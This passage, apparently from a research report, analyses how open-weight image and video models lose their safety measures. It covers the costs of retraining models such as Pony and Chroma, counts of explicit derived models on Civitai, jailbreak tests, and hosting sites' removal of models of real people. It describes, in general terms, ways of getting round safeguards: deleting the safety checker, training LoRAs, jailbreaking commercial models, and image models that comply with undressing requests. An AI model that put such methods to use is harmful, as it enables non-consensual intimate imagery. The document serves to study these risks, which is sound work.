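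According to a copy of the model card, *Pony Diffusion V6 XL*, subscribers to the project's chat server covered its costs, and another volunteer helped find the computing power. AstraliteHeart did not publish the number of GPU-hours, but *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting 16k* gives training times for another large SDXL derivative. Two versions each took a little less than a week on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about 1,300 GPU-hours. A third took about six days on 32 H100s, or about 4,600 GPU-hours, and cost $16,000 including mistakes. Its maker thought this run was about as long as Pony's. If so, Pony's training probably cost the low tens of thousands of dollars at most, not including captioning.

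AstraliteHeart still needed someone else's base model. The first choice for version 7 was Stable Diffusion 3, but Stability AI did not answer requests for access. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* announces a switch to AuraFlow, a model by a small independent team, partly because its licence allowed the project to make money. Version 7 arrived far behind schedule. A developer's decision to withhold a model can therefore slow these projects more than a filter would.

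### Chroma and its 105,000 hours

Chroma is the most expensive of these projects and the most explicit about restoring missing content. It is built on FLUX.1-schnell, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024 under a licence that allows almost any use. In the spring of 2025, lodestones wrote in *Chroma* that the unfinished model would be "fully uncensored, reintroducing missing anatomical concepts". Black Forest Labs had not described its training data in any detail, so outsiders could not tell whether it had filtered those concepts out or the model had learned them badly.

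lodestones chose 5 million pictures from a pool of 20 million, including anime, other art and photographs. Training had used more than 6,000 H100-hours by that spring. Diffus' *Chroma* (2025), a copy of the completion announcement on a page dated 3 September 2025, gives a final total of about 105,000. The work ended roughly 13 months after the base model's release.

The maker published hours but not dollars, so the cost depends on the rental price. *Reducing Diffusion Model Training Costs by 75% as an Independent Researcher* mentions a quote of nearly $3,000 for almost six days on eight H100s, or about $2.60 an hour. The post promotes a cheaper competitor, so its author had a reason to pick a high quote. But the SDXL retrainer's $16,000, which includes mistakes, comes to about $3.50 an hour.

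| Chroma's training | H100-hours | At $2.60 an hour | At $3.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| By spring 2025 | 6,000 | $15,600 | $21,000 |
| At completion | 105,000 | $273,000 | $367,500 |

Chroma cost roughly half the $600,000 spent on the first Stable Diffusion, and perhaps 3 or 4% of the roughly $10 million that press reports give for Stable Diffusion 3. It probably used more computation than the first Stable Diffusion, whose 150,000 hours were on an older and much slower processor.

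The $300,000 covered more than restoring nudity to a filtered model. lodestones also changed the design, replacing a 3.3-billion-parameter component with one of 250 million, which cut the model from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion. The replacement took only a day on a single consumer graphics card, but the smaller model still needed more training to work well without the lost parameters. FLUX.1-schnell had also been sped up to generate images in a few steps, and such models are harder to train further. Most of the 5 million pictures presumably served general purposes, since lodestones wanted "true base models" that other people could adapt to any subject.

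The figure is too low in other ways, because it leaves out lodestones's own labour, the collection of 20 million pictures and perhaps some failed experiments.

The 6,000-hour total might be closer to the training needed to restore the missing anatomy alone, but only if the model could already draw it by then. As the work went on, lodestones released successive versions, and the finished base model was number 48, according to *Chroma1-Base*. Testing each version's ability to draw explicit content would show how quickly that ability returned and how much of the remaining training went into other things. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

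An anonymous donor paid for most of this, and Fictional.ai, a company that also supports Pony Diffusion, contributed too. If one donor can cover hundreds of thousands of dollars, a cost of that size is not a reliable barrier, though the work may have to wait for a donor.

### The people who make sexual content

The makers of Chroma and Pony are unusual, and their public posts leave out most of the people around them. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports on interviews with 28 people who create sexual content with AI. The interviews took place between April and August 2025 and averaged 73 minutes. The group was fairly technical, but most were not machine-learning specialists. Eleven had written code before, eight worked in the technology industry, and three had formal education in AI.

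Sixteen of the 22 who made images used what Mink and colleagues call custom pipelines. These usually combined an open-weight model with LoRA files and other tools. Users might train some of the parts themselves or download them all. A moderator of one large community divided its members into people already experienced with AI, people who knew only ChatGPT, and beginners who had heard they could generate pornography. The experienced members taught the other two groups.

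A common motive was sexual interest, often in something too unusual for commercial pornography to supply, but many interviewees also enjoyed the technical problem. One said he would sit down for sexual reasons and get so absorbed in the software that he forgot about them. Another tried to generate whatever other people had failed to, reasoning that "if you can nail that, then you can nail anything". A safety measure that is hard to undo may attract people like this.

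Others wanted money, companionship, or a way to defy AI companies they regarded as censors. One interviewee had joined a group of gay men who found that the existing tools drew women's bodies well and men's badly, and who set out to fix this themselves. Their complaint was about unbalanced training data rather than a safety filter, but the remedy was the same as for filtered content, which is one reason it is hard to separate restoring that content from ordinary improvement.

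Three of the 28 interviewees said they had used some of the same skills to make NCII, although Mink and colleagues had recruited only through communities that prohibited sharing it. One trained a LoRA of a celebrity because none existed yet, then posted it on a public forum. Another made one for a paying client from a folder of photographs of a stranger's face, and never asked what the client did with it. Two other interviewees said they had turned down such requests. These numbers can't be used to estimate how common this is, because the sample was small and people had reason to conceal it.

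The interviewees who generated text differed from those who generated images. Only 5 of the 17 who generated text had built custom pipelines. Even those who could have run an open-weight language model generally preferred to jailbreak a company's model, using prompts to get around its restrictions. They had less need to retrain a model when a better one was available and could be jailbroken.

Mink and colleagues warn that their interviewees were probably more active and more skilled than most people who make this material. A survey of ordinary users would presumably find more downloading and less training.

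### Attempts that left no trace

These histories come almost entirely from people who finished their projects. Someone who gets poor results and gives up has little reason to write about it. The maker of the $16,000 SDXL derivative says there is little information about how people train large derived models, even successful ones. Unstable Diffusion's plan is public only because the group asked the public for money.

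Counting only successes makes restoration look easier than it is. If one attempt in five succeeds and each attempt costs $10,000, the community spends about $50,000 per success. A newcomer who reads only about the successful attempt will underestimate the risk of failure.

Small successes also go unrecorded when someone restores explicit content at home with a modest LoRA and never releases it. Makers seeking donations have good reason to publicise how much they spent. Both make restoration look more expensive than it often is. Unrecorded failures have the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

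A group's failure matters less to everyone else, who need only one group to succeed. If ten groups try independently and each has a 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The groups in these histories were not independent, because they shared code, data and advice, but sharing also raised each group's chances.

### From the first person's cost to everyone else's

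The projects and measurements so far suggest the following levels of cost. The dollar figures cover computing only.

| What someone does | Time | Money | Pictures needed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the safety checker | Minutes | None | None | Editing a little code, or copying someone who has |
| Trains a small add-on | Under an hour on one GPU | A few dollars at most | From a handful to about 1,000 | Following a tutorial |
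| Retrains a whole model | One to two weeks of computing, plus preparation | About $3,000 to $16,000 | Hundreds of thousands to 13 million | Considerable, with months of practice |
| Redesigns and retrains a large model, as Chroma's maker did | About a year | About $270,000 to $370,000 | 5 million, chosen from 20 million | Rare |
| Downloads someone else's result | Minutes to hours | None | None | Using a website |

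The last row describes most users. They pay nothing extra if a developer raises the cost of restoring explicit content from a few dollars to $300,000. They only need hardware, which they can rent cheaply. Replicate, which lets customers run an early version of *waifu-diffusion* on its servers, lists 1.1 million runs of the model at about a quarter of a cent each.

People also use derived models as base models. The Hugging Face page for AstraliteHeart's *pony-diffusion-v6* lists 47 fine-tuned models and 48 smaller add-ons built on it. Their makers started with a model that could already draw explicit pictures, so they only had to add a style or a character. Paid work spreads in the same way. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that most of the paid requests they studied were for LoRAs, which other people can keep using after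 the buyer has paid.

One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees described starting the day by downloading perhaps 200 gigabytes of files from Civitai, then generating one to three pictures. That much data is enough for a few dozen complete models. Such use depends on a site continuing to host the files, but while one does, the original training cost hardly matters to the people downloading them. lodestones's page for the finished Chroma base model records 43,404 downloads in one month. At the lower rental price, the training cost, which the donor had already paid, comes to about $6 per download.

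## Counting derived models: did filtered training data reduce explicit use?

Few groups have published what it took to put explicit content into an image model. Kamachee and colleagues measured the effect of filtering more broadly by counting the explicit models and pictures that users had posted on Civitai for three generations of Stable Diffusion. They found tens of thousands of explicit models made from version 1 and from SDXL, but fewer than two hundred from version 2, the only one of the three whose developer had announced filtering explicit pictures out of the training data. They call this a "notable empirical success story of data filtering". However, most of the gap arises because people avoided version 2 for harmless purposes too.

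### The count on Civitai

Civitai labels explicit material NSFW ("not safe for work") and everything else SFW, and it lets visitors hide NSFW material. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derived models under each label for each generation. They also searched for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" among pictures made with each generation and added up the results.

| Base model | NSFW models | NSFW models per SFW model | All derived models | NSFW share | Picture search results |
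|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 112,700 | 33% | over 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 1,120 | 17% | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 46,600 | 41% | over 300,000 |

The totals and shares are calculated from the published counts and ratios. For version 1, there are 37,075 explicit models, and the ratio of explicit models to others is 0.49, so there are about 75,700 others and 112,700 models in all.

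Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. The "nsfw" search for version 1 exceeded that limit, and SDXL's total of 300,000 suggests that all three of its searches did. The true gap in pictures between versions 1 and 2 is therefore more than 1,400-fold, larger than the gap in models.

### Splitting the 199-fold gap

Version 1 had 199 times as many explicit derived models as version 2. The number of explicit models is the number of all derived models multiplied by the explicit share, so the gap splits into two factors:

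- all derived models: 112,700 / 1,120 ≈ 101
- explicit share: 33% / 17% ≈ 2

If version 2 had been as popular as version 1 but had kept its own explicit share, users would have made about 18,800 explicit models from it, half as many as they made from version 1. If it had stayed unpopular but had version 1's explicit share, they would have made about 370 rather than 186. Version 2's general unpopularity therefore accounts for far more of the gap in explicit models than any reluctance to use it specifically for explicit content.

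The SFW models alone show much the same pattern. Users made about 75,700 of them from version 1 and 930 from version 2, an 81-fold difference. Someone who wanted to generate landscapes or spaceships had no direct reason to care that the training data lacked pornography.

Even the twofold difference in explicit share may not be entirely due to the filter, because Civitai as a whole became more explicit over time. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the explicit share of pictures on Civitai rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. Most of version 2's derived models probably date from the months after its release, while people kept making them from version 1 for years. The trend would then have raised version 1's explicit share more than version 2's. It may also explain part of SDXL's 41%, since SDXL came out in July 2023.

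### Why people avoided version 2 altogether

The filter could still have caused much of the 101-fold gap in the total number of derived models, because it also removed ordinary pictures of people. A portrait artist with no interest in nudity had a reason to stay with version 1. So did anyone who made both explicit and harmless models and didn't want to maintain two sets of tools.

But the new text encoder probably drove people away too. Fortune (2022) attributed the loss of artists' styles and celebrities to the encoder rather than the filter. Users also had to learn a different way of writing prompts. Stability AI recommended "negative prompts", which list what a picture should not contain, and said they worked even better in version 2.1 than in 2.0.

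Less visibly, the new encoder prevented people who made derived models from carrying some of their work over from version 1 to version 2. According to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the U-Nets of the two versions are almost the same size, at 860 and 865 million parameters, but each piece of the prompt reaches the U-Net as a list of 768 numbers in version 1 and 1,024 in version 2. A LoRA's correction for a matrix with 768 columns does not fit one with 1,024, so LoRAs that changed how version 1 read its prompts did not work with version 2. Users could not merge whole models across the two generations either.

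Version 1 had a three-month start. Each derived model that someone published for it gave the next person another reason to choose it, so a moderate early disadvantage for version 2 could have grown into a very large one. As a result, a count taken years later cannot show how much of the hundredfold gap was due to the filter and how much to the encoder. For example, the filter could have driven away half of the early users and the encoder half of the rest, with the gap widening from there.

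Version 2 does not seem to have made much worse pictures than version 1.5 in general. Podell and colleagues asked people to choose their favourite among pictures from four models: SDXL with and without an extra refinement step, version 1.5 and version 2.1. The SDXL models won 85% of the choices, version 1.5 won 7.9% and version 2.1 won 6.7%. Among the choices that went to an older model, version 1.5 led by only 54% to 46%. The test used unmodified models and general prompts, and one restricted to pictures of people might have shown a wider difference. Still, a slight lead in quality would not by itself explain why people made a hundred times as many models derived from version 1.5.

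Stability AI loosened the filter after thirteen days and reported better anatomy in version 2.1, but developers of derived models did not switch to it. This is weak evidence against the strict filter being the main cause, because the extra training was short and many users had already decided against version 2. SDXL doesn't separate the explanations either, because it also differed from version 2 in several ways.

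The filter's effect on explicit derived models could therefore be anything from twofold or less to nearly the whole 199-fold gap. It was probably well above twofold, given how many complaints were about missing nudity and badly drawn people. Kamachee and colleagues call the evidence a strong association and mention other possible causes only briefly, but those causes carry more weight in the decomposition.

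### An unfiltered model was one download away

Even if the filter had caused the entire gap, the count would say little about how hard it was to undo. Let R be the cost of teaching version 2 the missing content, and S what a user would give up by choosing version 1 instead. Someone who simply wants explicit pictures will retrain version 2 only if

R < S

People liked version 1's pictures about as much as version 2's, so for most users S was close to zero, or even negative. An hour of work and a few dollars of computing would have been enough to deter them from undoing the filter. The low count shows that R exceeded S for nearly everyone, but R could still have been small enough for a determined hobbyist to undo the filter in an afternoon.

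The 186 explicit models show that some people tried to retrain version 2 to make explicit pictures, though we can't judge from an explicit tag how well their models worked. The models seem to have attracted little interest. Version 2 has about 0.7 explicit picture results per explicit derived model, compared with at least 4.8 for version 1. The retrained models may have produced poor pictures because the base model gave them so little to build on, in which case the filter was fairly durable. Or they may have worked well enough, but nobody had a reason to switch from version 1.

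FLUX.1 is a useful contrast because it made much better pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its users had more to lose by going back to an older model. But it drew some anatomy badly enough that Chroma's maker set out to restore that anatomy. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images, and 95% were LoRAs. FLUX.1 was the base for 1,844 of the surveyed models. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which Stability AI trained on filtered data and released nearly three months after FLUX.1, was the base for 11.

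That is a 168-fold difference, close to the gap between versions 1 and 2. Outsiders can't tell whether FLUX.1's training data was also filtered, and the survey also includes models that copy protected characters. But gaps in what FLUX.1 could draw evidently did not keep people from adapting it. Many people who wanted the model for its other qualities thought it worth training a small add-on to supply the missing content.

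### Wan 2.x: a reported filter and a large explicit following

Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight video models from Alibaba, looks like a counterexample to version 2. Alibaba reported scoring all its training data for explicitness and filtering out inappropriate content, yet Wan is now among the models people use most for explicit video.

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums, three of them explicit. They also counted videos on Civitai, and derived models on both Civitai and a site that archives its models. The table shows four families' shares of the results for all ten, with the SFW share followed by the NSFW share.

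| Video model | Reddit results | Derived models | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| CogVideoX | 8% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 0.04% / 0.02% |

Wan leads in explicit derived models and explicit videos, and comes second to Stable Video Diffusion on the explicit Reddit forums. The evidence that makers of explicit content especially prefer Wan varies by measure. On Reddit, its share of explicit results is about two and a half times its share of harmless ones. On Civitai, people use Wan for almost all videos, explicit or not, so the two shares are nearly equal, at 94% and 91%.

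Some of the Reddit figures may be wrong because the model names "Wan", "Cosmos" and "Mochi" are also ordinary words that can appear in posts unrelated to video models. Kamachee and colleagues could hardly have checked every result.

Actual abuse follows a similar pattern. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 8,203 videos from one forum over 41 days in early 2026 and used a commercial detector to identify the model that made each one. The detector attributed 66.5% to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the next most common.

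Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's filter was not a strong safeguard, but they add that nobody can properly assess it because Alibaba did not publish its cut-off or say how much material it removed. The researchers asked the company for details and got no reply. Stability AI, by contrast, had published a cut-off for version 2, so outsiders at least knew how strict its filter was meant to be.

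Alibaba may have filtered so loosely that Wan learned explicit content anyway. Or it may have filtered strictly, and users then put the content back with LoRAs, since Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons for video models, many of them explicit. A large number of explicit LoRAs fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, because people have less need to train add-ons for a model that can already produce explicit video. Strict filtering can therefore raise or lower the number of explicit derived models, depending on whether users think the base model is worth training add-ons for.

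Many people also use Wan for image-to-video generation, which depends less on what the model learned in training. The user supplies a photograph, and the model animates it for a few seconds. The photograph already shows what the person looks like, so the user does not have to train a LoRA of that person first. *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes 71% of the videos of private individuals to Wan, compared with 61% of the videos of celebrities. An image model trained without nudity has to invent a naked body from a written description, but a video model may start from a picture that already shows one, if an image model has made that picture.

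CogVideoX is the only other family with a reported filter. Its explicit share is below its harmless share on all three measures. Mochi 1's explicit share is also lower on both measures that cover it, although its developer reported no filtering. Only two of the ten families have a reported filter, and neither filter is usefully described, so we can't tell from the video models whether filtering works. But Wan shows that a developer's report of filtering is a poor guide to how people will use the model.

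### Are derived models more harmful than their base models?

In these counts, each explicit derived model represents a safety measure that someone has undone or avoided. The counts don't measure whether these models produce more harmful pictures, and tests of that have had conflicting results.

In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face against three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful pictures it would otherwise avoid. Earlier studies had tested only a few well-known models and usually let an automatic detector decide whether an attack had succeeded. Han and colleagues found that relying on a detector greatly overestimates the practical risk, because it may flag a picture that has drifted from the prompt or broken up into something no viewer would accept. They therefore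 introduced a stricter success rate, which counts a harmful picture only if it matches the request and looks plausible.

By that measure, many derived models kept a fair degree of safety even though nobody had added safeguards afterwards. Fine-tuning had weakened safety much more in some models than in others. Han and colleagues also identified a high-risk group, which they reported to Hugging Face. Some were openly made for explicit content, but others looked harmless until tests showed what they could produce, so a count of NSFW tags would miss them.

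Older results look worse for derived models. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models from Hugging Face, all base models or official variants, and the five most downloaded from Civitai, all derived models. None belonged to the version 2 generation, another sign of its unpopularity. Together the models generated 8,000 images from prompts for nudity, sex and violence. On average, 35.5% of each model's images were safe, and the Civitai models produced more harmful images than the Hugging Face ones. Stable Diffusion 3, which had filtered training data, was the safest at 55%, and a Civitai model was the least safe at 18%.

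Schneider and Hagendorff relied only on an automatic detector, a practice that Han and colleagues criticise, so some of the images they counted as harmful may have been unusable. They also chose the most popular derived models on a site with a lot of explicit content. Han and colleagues sampled far more models from a more general site, so both results could be right.

Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models in their survey and 18 of the base models, and had an AI model score the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. Across all 34 harmful prompts, derived models averaged 3.12, practically the same as the base models' 3.07. On prompts that matched a derived model's advertised purpose, the average rose to 3.42. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of specialisation, but they compare it with the base models' average over all the prompts. If sexual prompts produce higher scores from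 every model, part of the difference comes from the prompts.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found no clear tendency for derived models to produce more harmful images than standard ones in any category it tested. For hate speech, 70% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were harmful, compared with 36% from a popular derivative of SDXL. The comparison covered only five models, and people seldom fine-tune a model to make hateful images, so it provides little evidence about models that people fine-tune to make sexual images.

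Fine-tuning seems to make a model more harmful mainly in the subject its maker chose, as one would expect from a LoRA trained on a few hundred pictures of one thing. An explicit tag on a derived model is therefore fair evidence that someone added or strengthened a particular kind of sexual content, but weaker evidence that the model will produce anything else its base model could not.

### What tags and search results leave out

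Totals vary widely with the counting method. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 explicit models for version 1 on Civitai alone, while Wang and colleagues found 4,812 for versions 1 and 2 combined across eight sites. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords and kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised a restricted purpose, which is a much narrower test than Civitai's tag.

The generations rank differently in the two counts. Kamachee and colleagues found about twice as many explicit models for version 1 as for SDXL. In the Monet survey, SDXL and the families that descend from it account for 14,246 models, about three times as many as the first two versions together. Most of those come from Illustrious and Pony, two retrained versions of SDXL that Civitai lists as separate base models, so a search for SDXL may miss them. This problem could not have hidden thousands of explicit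 models derived from version 2, so it doesn't affect the contrast between versions 1 and 2.

However, that contrast depends on a single site. Kamachee and colleagues looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups and found no way to count anything on most of them. Civitai is probably the best place to look, because it and its main archive held 79% of the models in Wang and colleagues' survey. But if a group retrained version 2 and shared the result in a private chat, that model would not appear in any count.

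The number of models is also a poor measure of how much people use them. The models in that survey averaged about 8,800 downloads, but twelve had more than a million and one had 19 million. A single good explicit model made from version 2 could in principle have served everyone who wanted one. The near absence of version 2 pictures on Civitai suggests that this didn't happen, and the picture searches are better evidence on this than the model count.

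None of these figures measures harm directly. Searching for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems, so Kamachee and colleagues assume that the more people use a model for explicit content, the more they use it for NCII. They acknowledge that some explicit AI videos are in a cartoon or anime style, but they saw no sign that people used any of the video models they studied disproportionately for such content. Some image models, however, such as Pony, specialise in unrealistic character art. SDXL's high explicit share may partly reflect such models, whose pictures often don't depict real people.

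The same searches showed no sign of one of the largest known cases of abuse. For comparison, Kamachee and colleagues included Grok Imagine, a video generator that the American company xAI runs on its own servers and deliberately allows to make explicit content. In November 2025 its explicit share on Reddit was 0.58 times its harmless share, compared with 1.39 times for Wan. In late December, people began using Grok's image-editing feature to undress real people in photographs, and at the peak it produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour.

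## What happened when hosting sites removed models

Most people who use a retrained model get it from a hosting site, so deleting it there can make it harder to obtain even after the developer's safety measure has failed. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. The ban was a second natural experiment, since the periods before and after it can be compared, although several other things changed at Civitai that month.

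### What the two sites carried before the ban

Civitai is a site for people who generate pictures and videos. Members publish models with sample images and searchable tags. They can also generate pictures on the site, paying in a currency called Buzz that costs a dollar per thousand. Ghosh and colleagues report that in November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Civitai counted 446,000 LoRAs trained there in 2024, a figure cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

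Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind, and image models are a small part of them. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The site also offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, 80% of them LoRAs, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The 100 most popular models, 0.3% of the set, had about 1.43 million downloads, almost a tenth of the total. Of those 100, 97 depicted women.

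Members used the tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, but one had shared 975. Tips for all these models totaled only about $1,500, so most uploaders can't have been motivated by them.

Hawkins and colleagues then compared the two sites. They took models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, dropped those that few people used, and classified the rest by hand. They counted a model as sexual only if its name advertised that purpose. The table gives the sum of their figures for the two families.

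| | Hugging Face | Civitai (LoRAs only) |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of real people | 197 | 1,884 |
| Downloads of those models | about 78,000 a month | about 1.48 million since upload |
| Openly sexual models | 222 | 397 |
| Downloads of those models | about 703,000 a month | about 730,000 since upload |

Hugging Face was already a large source of sexual models, but people who wanted a model of a particular person mostly went to Civitai.

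Both sites had rules against sexual images of real people made without their consent. Civitai's rule covered the pictures on its pages but not what a model could produce once someone had downloaded it. An uploader could therefore advertise a model of an actress with clothed samples and stay within the rules. Some descriptions hinted at the real purpose, and one mentioned that the model had been trained on explicit pictures.

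Civitai enforced its rule about children more firmly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models that advertised photorealistic images of minors. They checked only names, tags and descriptions, so they would have missed a model whose listing hid its purpose. Still, the contrast suggests that a host can keep prohibited models from being openly advertised when it actively looks for them.

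### Payment companies and the May 2025 ban

Civitai had already tried a smaller ban. Its "bounties" let members offer Buzz to whoever best fulfilled a request. Ghosh and colleagues studied 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for a real person's likeness. Of those 323, 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, though someone else could still use a LoRA made for a non-sexual request to create sexual pictures. Explicit bounties, whether or not they involved a real person, paid about $6 on average.

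In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, but members kept posting them. The site's standard notice that only non-sexual images of the person were allowed was missing from 42% of the sexual requests. Ghosh and colleagues blame weak enforcement rather than a lack of policy. They did not compare the rate of requests before and after the ban, so it may have deterred some people.

Payment companies had more influence. In the spring of 2025 they pressed Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme sexual content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai also stopped members from earning money with images of real people and made such images harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processor despite these changes and would stop taking cards on 23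 May.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, banned every model and image based on a real person, regardless of whether the person was clothed or famous. The ban also covered fan art of a film character if it looked like the actor. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change that week. It also cited new laws and said such models might return if the industry found a way to verify consent.

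The site deleted at least 50,000 models, more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted, but their data ended in December 2024, when members were uploading almost 2,400 a month. Five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000, and some models of real people presumably lacked the "Celebrity" tag.

The timing makes the ban's effect hard to isolate. Within about a month, Civitai restricted other sexual content, hid and demonetised images of real people, lost card payments, and then removed the models. Any of these could have caused a drop in activity on the site.

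### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai members had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the payment trouble became public. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them generic names that didn't identify the people depicted, and a separate website listed where to find each one. 404 Media found the copies by checking that website against a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich.

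About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. This is a minimum, because it includes only copies that 404 Media could find through the index.

Hugging Face's policy forbade sexual content made without consent, but it was unclear whether this covered models that could produce such content. Hawkins and colleagues thought models of real people probably broke another clause, which forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned these models. In practice, the company mostly seems to have waited for complaints before acting.

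Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article. It also found one meant for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness, which had been on the site for almost five months. That model must have been uploaded about three months before Civitai's ban, so the ban was not the reason it was there. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left others, along with the accounts that had uploaded most of them.

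Only a few people had uploaded much of the archive, so closing their accounts would have been an obvious step. Hawkins and colleagues had recommended banning prolific uploaders for the same reason.

Other members took their models to Tensor.Art, a smaller rival of Civitai. In July 2025 it too restricted pornographic and celebrity models, a change that 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* again attributed to payment processors. A processor can push several sites to restrict content at once, but it has less influence over a site like Hugging Face, which does not depend on card payments from people who make sexual images.

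By the following year, Civitai had separated its explicit content from the rest but still hosted it. It turned its safe-for-work section into a standalone site that accepted cards, and TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that it moved all mature content to a second web address in April 2026. The ban on depicting real people was a separate rule, but the split shows that payment pressure can lead a company to move explicit material without removing it.

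### Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5

The models Civitai deleted were mostly small add-ons. Removing an unfiltered base model could in principle have a larger effect, because every add-on needs a base model to run. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it and Stability AI had quarrelled over two years earlier. Runway did not announce a reason, but the deletion came eight months after David Thiel's report on LAION-5B.

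Other users re-uploaded the same weights to Hugging Face within days, as the licence allowed. Software that loaded the model from its old address stopped working until someone changed a line of code.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still easy to get several months after its publisher withdrew it. When Hawkins and colleagues checked Hugging Face around the end of 2024, it was getting over 3 million downloads a month, more than twice as many as the most popular version of Flux. Many of these downloads were probably automated, so the figure isn't a count of people.

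A withdrawal like this is easier to undo than Civitai's ban. There was only one set of files to restore, its name was well known, and hosting it broke no rule. Anyone restoring Civitai's models had to save tens of thousands of files, disguise them, and maintain an index so that others could find them.

### Tools that run on the host's own servers

Hugging Face can't control a model after someone has downloaded it, but it has more control over Spaces, which are apps that run on its servers. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined how Hugging Face used that control in July 2026. In the first of three tests, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produced images or video. About 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Most of those that checked their output used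 Stable Diffusion's original safety checker from 2022.

Next, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it to undress her, without trying to trick it. Seven of the nine models complied. One request per model is a very small test, but someone who wants such a picture needs only one model that works.

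To see what people ask for, the researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests for a week and returned only an error message. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. Of 1,081 distinct requests, about 790 (73%) were sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95% of cases, and 6.7% involved a minor.

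Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual use would attract more such requests. It could also be too high, because a person who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. The researchers removed duplicates but did not track individual users, so a few persistent people could have sent a large share of the requests, and the 73% can't be read as a share of users. An AI model also did most of the classifying, with human checks on a sample. Even with these limits, the demand does not look small.

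Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of editing tools, but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan quoted both statements two days later in a letter released by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked the company to say by 20 August what it had tried, who was responsible for preventing misuse of a Space, and how many Spaces it had removed.

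The company's technical point is partly right. Each Space runs code its author wrote, so no single filter would fit them all. But Hugging Face could require a checker before it lists an image-editing Space, or stop running those that lack one. Users could not switch off a checker in a Space, so even the flawed 2022 checker would be more useful there than it was in the downloadable software.

Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. By November, Nvidia had bought Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, still questioned how well the site enforced its content policy, this time over language models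 whose safeguards users had removed.

### What the law requires of developers and hosts

Transformer reported in July 2025 that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making NCII. Most laws dealt with the images and the people who shared them.

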